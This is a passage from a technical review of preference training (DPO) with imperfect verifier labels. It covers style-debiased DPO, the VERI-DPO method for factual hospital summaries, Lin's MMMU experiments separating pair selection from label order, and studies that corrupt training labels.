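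The remedy, style-debiased DPO (SD-DPO), reverses the labels on the ties and gives them a lower weight, so that their push against the reference style equals the other pairs' push towards it. In the example above, each of the 85 ties would have a weight of 15/85, or about 0.18. The style pushes then cancel in the first step, leaving the factual push from the other 15 pairs.

The cancellation didn't last through training. On QuALITY, the average answer was 28 words before preference training, 15 words after plain DPO and 200 words after SD-DPO, which also led the model to give reasons before its answer. Accuracy rose from 56.2% to an average of 58.6% over three runs, each measured at its best point. Some of this gain may come from writing out reasons rather than from a cleaner factual signal. By the end of training, 14% of the answers reached the length limit, typically repeating a sentence.

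Discarding the ties protected the model but didn't improve it. At the same learning rate, plain DPO ended at 54.6% when trained on all QuALITY pairs and at 55.6% or 56.3% when trained on the filtered pairs, depending on how GPT-5 mini had scored them. The filtered runs were also much shorter, which alone would have kept the model closer to its starting point.

The number of pairs that count as ties depends heavily on the scoring method. For the multiple-choice questions in QuALITY, GPT-5 mini marked about 11% of the rejected answers wrong when it compared them only with the reference answer. When it had the story and a stricter scoring rule, it marked about 33% wrong. Yamamoto and Kawahara did not have humans check either figure.

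### Building pairs with a verifier whose flags are mostly wrong

As the previous section described, Liu and colleagues built pairs of hospital summaries with a verifier whose high-confidence flags for contradicted claims were right only 29% of the time. Their method, VERI-DPO, relies on the total for each summary. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote eight summaries for each prompt, and each summary received a score:

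score = supported claims − 3 × contradicted claims − 0.5 × claims the records don't address + 0.25 × all claims, up to 12 − penalties for repetition and template text

The two summaries in a pair had to differ by at least 2 in score and by at most six in number of claims. The verifier could mark at most two claims in the chosen summary as contradicted. The limits on flags already described also applied.

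These rules left 1,513 pairs from 2,160 prompts. The bonus for claims and the limit on the difference in claims keep a summary from being preferred just because it contains few claims. For the same reason, when Liu and colleagues chose between versions of the trained model, they accepted only those whose summaries were at least 95% as long as the original model's and had at most 0.5 fewer claims on average.

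The verifier found an average of 4.3 more contradicted claims in rejected summaries than in chosen ones, but most of that gap is probably error. If 29% of the claims it marked as contradicted really were, and about 7% of the other claims were too, the true gap would be 4.3 × (0.29 − 0.07), or about one claim per summary.

Liu and colleagues compared VERI-DPO with the original model, with supervised fine-tuning on the chosen summaries, and with a system that writes eight summaries and returns the one the verifier likes best. GPT-4o served as a second judge and played no part in building the pairs or selecting the model. The results cover 120 prompts from 20 patients:

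| System | Contradicted claims, own verifier | Contradicted claims, GPT-4o | Supported claims per summary, GPT-4o | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10.7% | 11.6% | 12.0 | 1,855 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 10.1% | 10.0% | 12.8 | 1,865 |
| Best of eight | 3.4% | 8.3% | 14.4 | 1,900 |
| VERI-DPO | 1.9% | 6.4% | 14.6 | 2,159 |

The share of contradicted claims fell by 82% according to the verifier that had ordered the preference pairs, and by 45% according to GPT-4o. Much of the apparent gain therefore reflects the verifier's biases, but a substantial part doesn't. Two researchers in clinical text generation also compared 50 pairs of summaries without knowing which system had written them. They preferred VERI-DPO for factual faithfulness in 56 of their 100 judgments and the original model in 18. VERI-DPO's summaries were longer and contained more supported claims, so it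 didn't achieve this by leaving things out.

The improvement was much smaller on 1,000 patients from a newer dataset, for which Liu and colleagues fixed all settings in advance. By GPT-4o's count, contradicted claims fell from 11.2% to 10.2%.

To find out which parts of the method mattered, they built three other sets of pairs from the same prompts and trained three models on each set:

| How pairs were built | Contradicted claims, own verifier | Contradicted claims, GPT-4o |
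|---|---|---|
| Full method | 1.3% | 7.4% |
| No conditions on flags | 2.0% | 7.1% |
| No guards on coverage or repetition | 1.6% | 8.6% |
| Random pairs in random order | 10.3% | 10.2% |

Removing the conditions on individual flags caused no measurable harm according to GPT-4o's count, as one might expect when most flags are wrong. Removing the guards on coverage and repetition did make the summaries worse, even though the gap in flagged claims was wider.

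Ordering the two summaries in each pair at random amounts to a noise rate of 50%, and the model performed about as well after this training as before it. This is the closest any of the four experiments came to a noise test on factuality pairs, but it changed which summaries were paired as well as the labels. Only 6% of the random pairs contained the same two summaries as the full method's pairs. Reversing half of the full method's 1,513 labels would have isolated the effect of the order.

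### Separating the choice of pairs from the order of answers

*When Good Verifiers Go Bad* (Lin, 2026) comes closer to separating the two. The experiments train vision-language models on MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images. In the main test, Qwen3-VL-4B wrote four answers to each of 700 questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored them without seeing the correct answer, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each question became a preference pair. Lin then measured accuracy on 200 other questions.

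Of the 230 usable pairs, 12% were flips, with a wrong answer chosen over a right one. The chosen answer was right in only 41%. If these percentages refer to the same pairs, both answers were wrong in about 47%, far more than the share that were flips.

Lin's selection method keeps a pair only if the verifier's score for the chosen answer is at least 0.9, whatever it thinks of the rejected one. This left 121 pairs, of which 4.6% were flips and 64% had a correct chosen answer. Lin also trained models on pairs ordered by the known correct answers, both for all questions and for the selected ones. The table gives held-out accuracy, averaged over three training runs:

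| Pairs | Verifier's order | True order |
|---|---|---|
| All | 50.5% | 51.2% |
| Selected | 54.0% | 54.8% |

Replacing the verifier's order with the true order added 0.7 points on all pairs and 0.8 on the selected ones. Selecting pairs added 3.5 points with the verifier's order and 3.6 with the true order. With the true order, neither set contains flips, so fewer flips can't explain why the selected pairs did better. The selected questions must have been more useful for training, or the full set must have contained pairs that did harm even in the right order. The untrained model scored 51.4%, so DPO on all pairs did not improve it even with perfect labels.

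Other methods fell in between. The debiased loss rDPO, set to a flip rate of 10%, reached 52.0%. A rule that required a high score for the chosen answer and a low one for the rejected answer reached 52.7%. Supervised fine-tuning on the selected chosen answers, without DPO, reached 53.1%. Because rDPO with the verifier's labels did better than plain DPO with true labels, its advantage probably doesn't come only from correcting for flipped labels.

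All of these scores come from the same 200 questions, so a difference of 0.8 points amounts to fewer than two questions, and even the effect of selection amounts to about seven. Averaging over training runs doesn't remove the uncertainty that comes from using so few questions.

The small effect of the true order also seems specific to the 4-billion-parameter model. Lin ran the comparison with two larger models and a second verifier, with one training run each:

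| Model | Verifier | Untrained | All pairs, verifier's order | All pairs, true order | Selected pairs, verifier's order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.4% | 50.6% | 51.1% | 53.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.4% | 52.1% | 51.7% | 52.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.6% | 45.3% | 50.3% | 49.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 45.9% | 49.4% | 48.4% |
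| Qwen3-VL-8B | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53.3% | 53.8% | 55.6% | 55.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.3% | 48.4% | 51.3% | 51.0% |

For the two larger models, correcting the order raised accuracy by 1.8 to 5.0 points, slightly more than selection did. Label errors therefore lowered these models' accuracy, although the errors look almost harmless in the main test alone.

Across the six combinations, DPO with the verifier's order raised accuracy by an average of 3.5 points on questions that had also supplied training pairs but lowered it by 1.4 points on held-out questions. A developer who checked only the training questions would have missed the drop.

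When Lin applied the rule of choosing pairs with a wide score gap and kept the 40% with the widest, the share of pairs whose chosen answer was right fell from 52% to 47%. Keeping the 40% whose chosen answer scored highest instead raised the share to 87%. Part of that advantage may come from easy questions, where every answer is right and scores high, so the gap is small. The chosen answer in such a pair counts as right even though the rejected answer is right too.

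An MMMU answer is right or wrong as a whole, so a verifier's errors can't partly cancel out within it, as they can across the claims of a long answer. Because Lin's experiments concern the correctness of whole answers, their numbers don't carry over directly to pairs ordered by factual precision.

### The missing test of flip rates

None of the four experiments varied the flip rate while keeping the pairs the same. Lin raised the selection threshold in steps, but the flip rate fell from 12% to 4.5% at the first step and stayed there, while the number of pairs fell from 230 to 132. Accuracy on the training questions rose by 10.7 points after that first step, compared with 2.0 without selection. In separate runs with equal numbers of pairs, accuracy rose by 8.7 points with selected pairs and 6.5 with randomly drawn ones, so the lower flip rate can explain only part of the improvement.

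*Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson, 2026) compares two ways of labelling pairs of summaries. An earlier method always prefers the summary from beam search, which looks for the most probable text. That rule is a weak guide to individual pairs. On news articles, Llama 3.2's beam-search summaries averaged 86.1 on an automatic factuality metric, while summaries written by choosing the most probable next word each time averaged 83.6. Ye and colleagues scored both summaries with two imperfect metrics and kept a pair only if the metrics agreed on the winner. They report that training on these pairs produced more factual summaries than the earlier method did, but their procedure changed the pairs as well as the labels, and the share of reversed labels under either method is unknown.

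The closest controlled test of corrupted labels is in mathematics. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) describes a test that replaced 20% of the correct final answers with "0" and then ran several rounds of DPO on solutions the model had written. A corrupted answer does harm when the model writes a solution ending in 0, because training then rewards that solution. The model produced such matches in 28.1% of samples when it made many attempts per problem, and in 4.3% when it made two. The same errors in the reference answers can therefore cause few or many wrong training examples, depending on how many attempts the model makes. The test used only one corruption rate and covered only final answers to mathematics problems.

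Several experiments have flipped general preference labels at several set rates. For example, Luo and colleagues flipped labels at random, and Xu and colleagues flipped them based on features of the answers. No published study seems to have done the same with pairs of long answers ordered by factuality.
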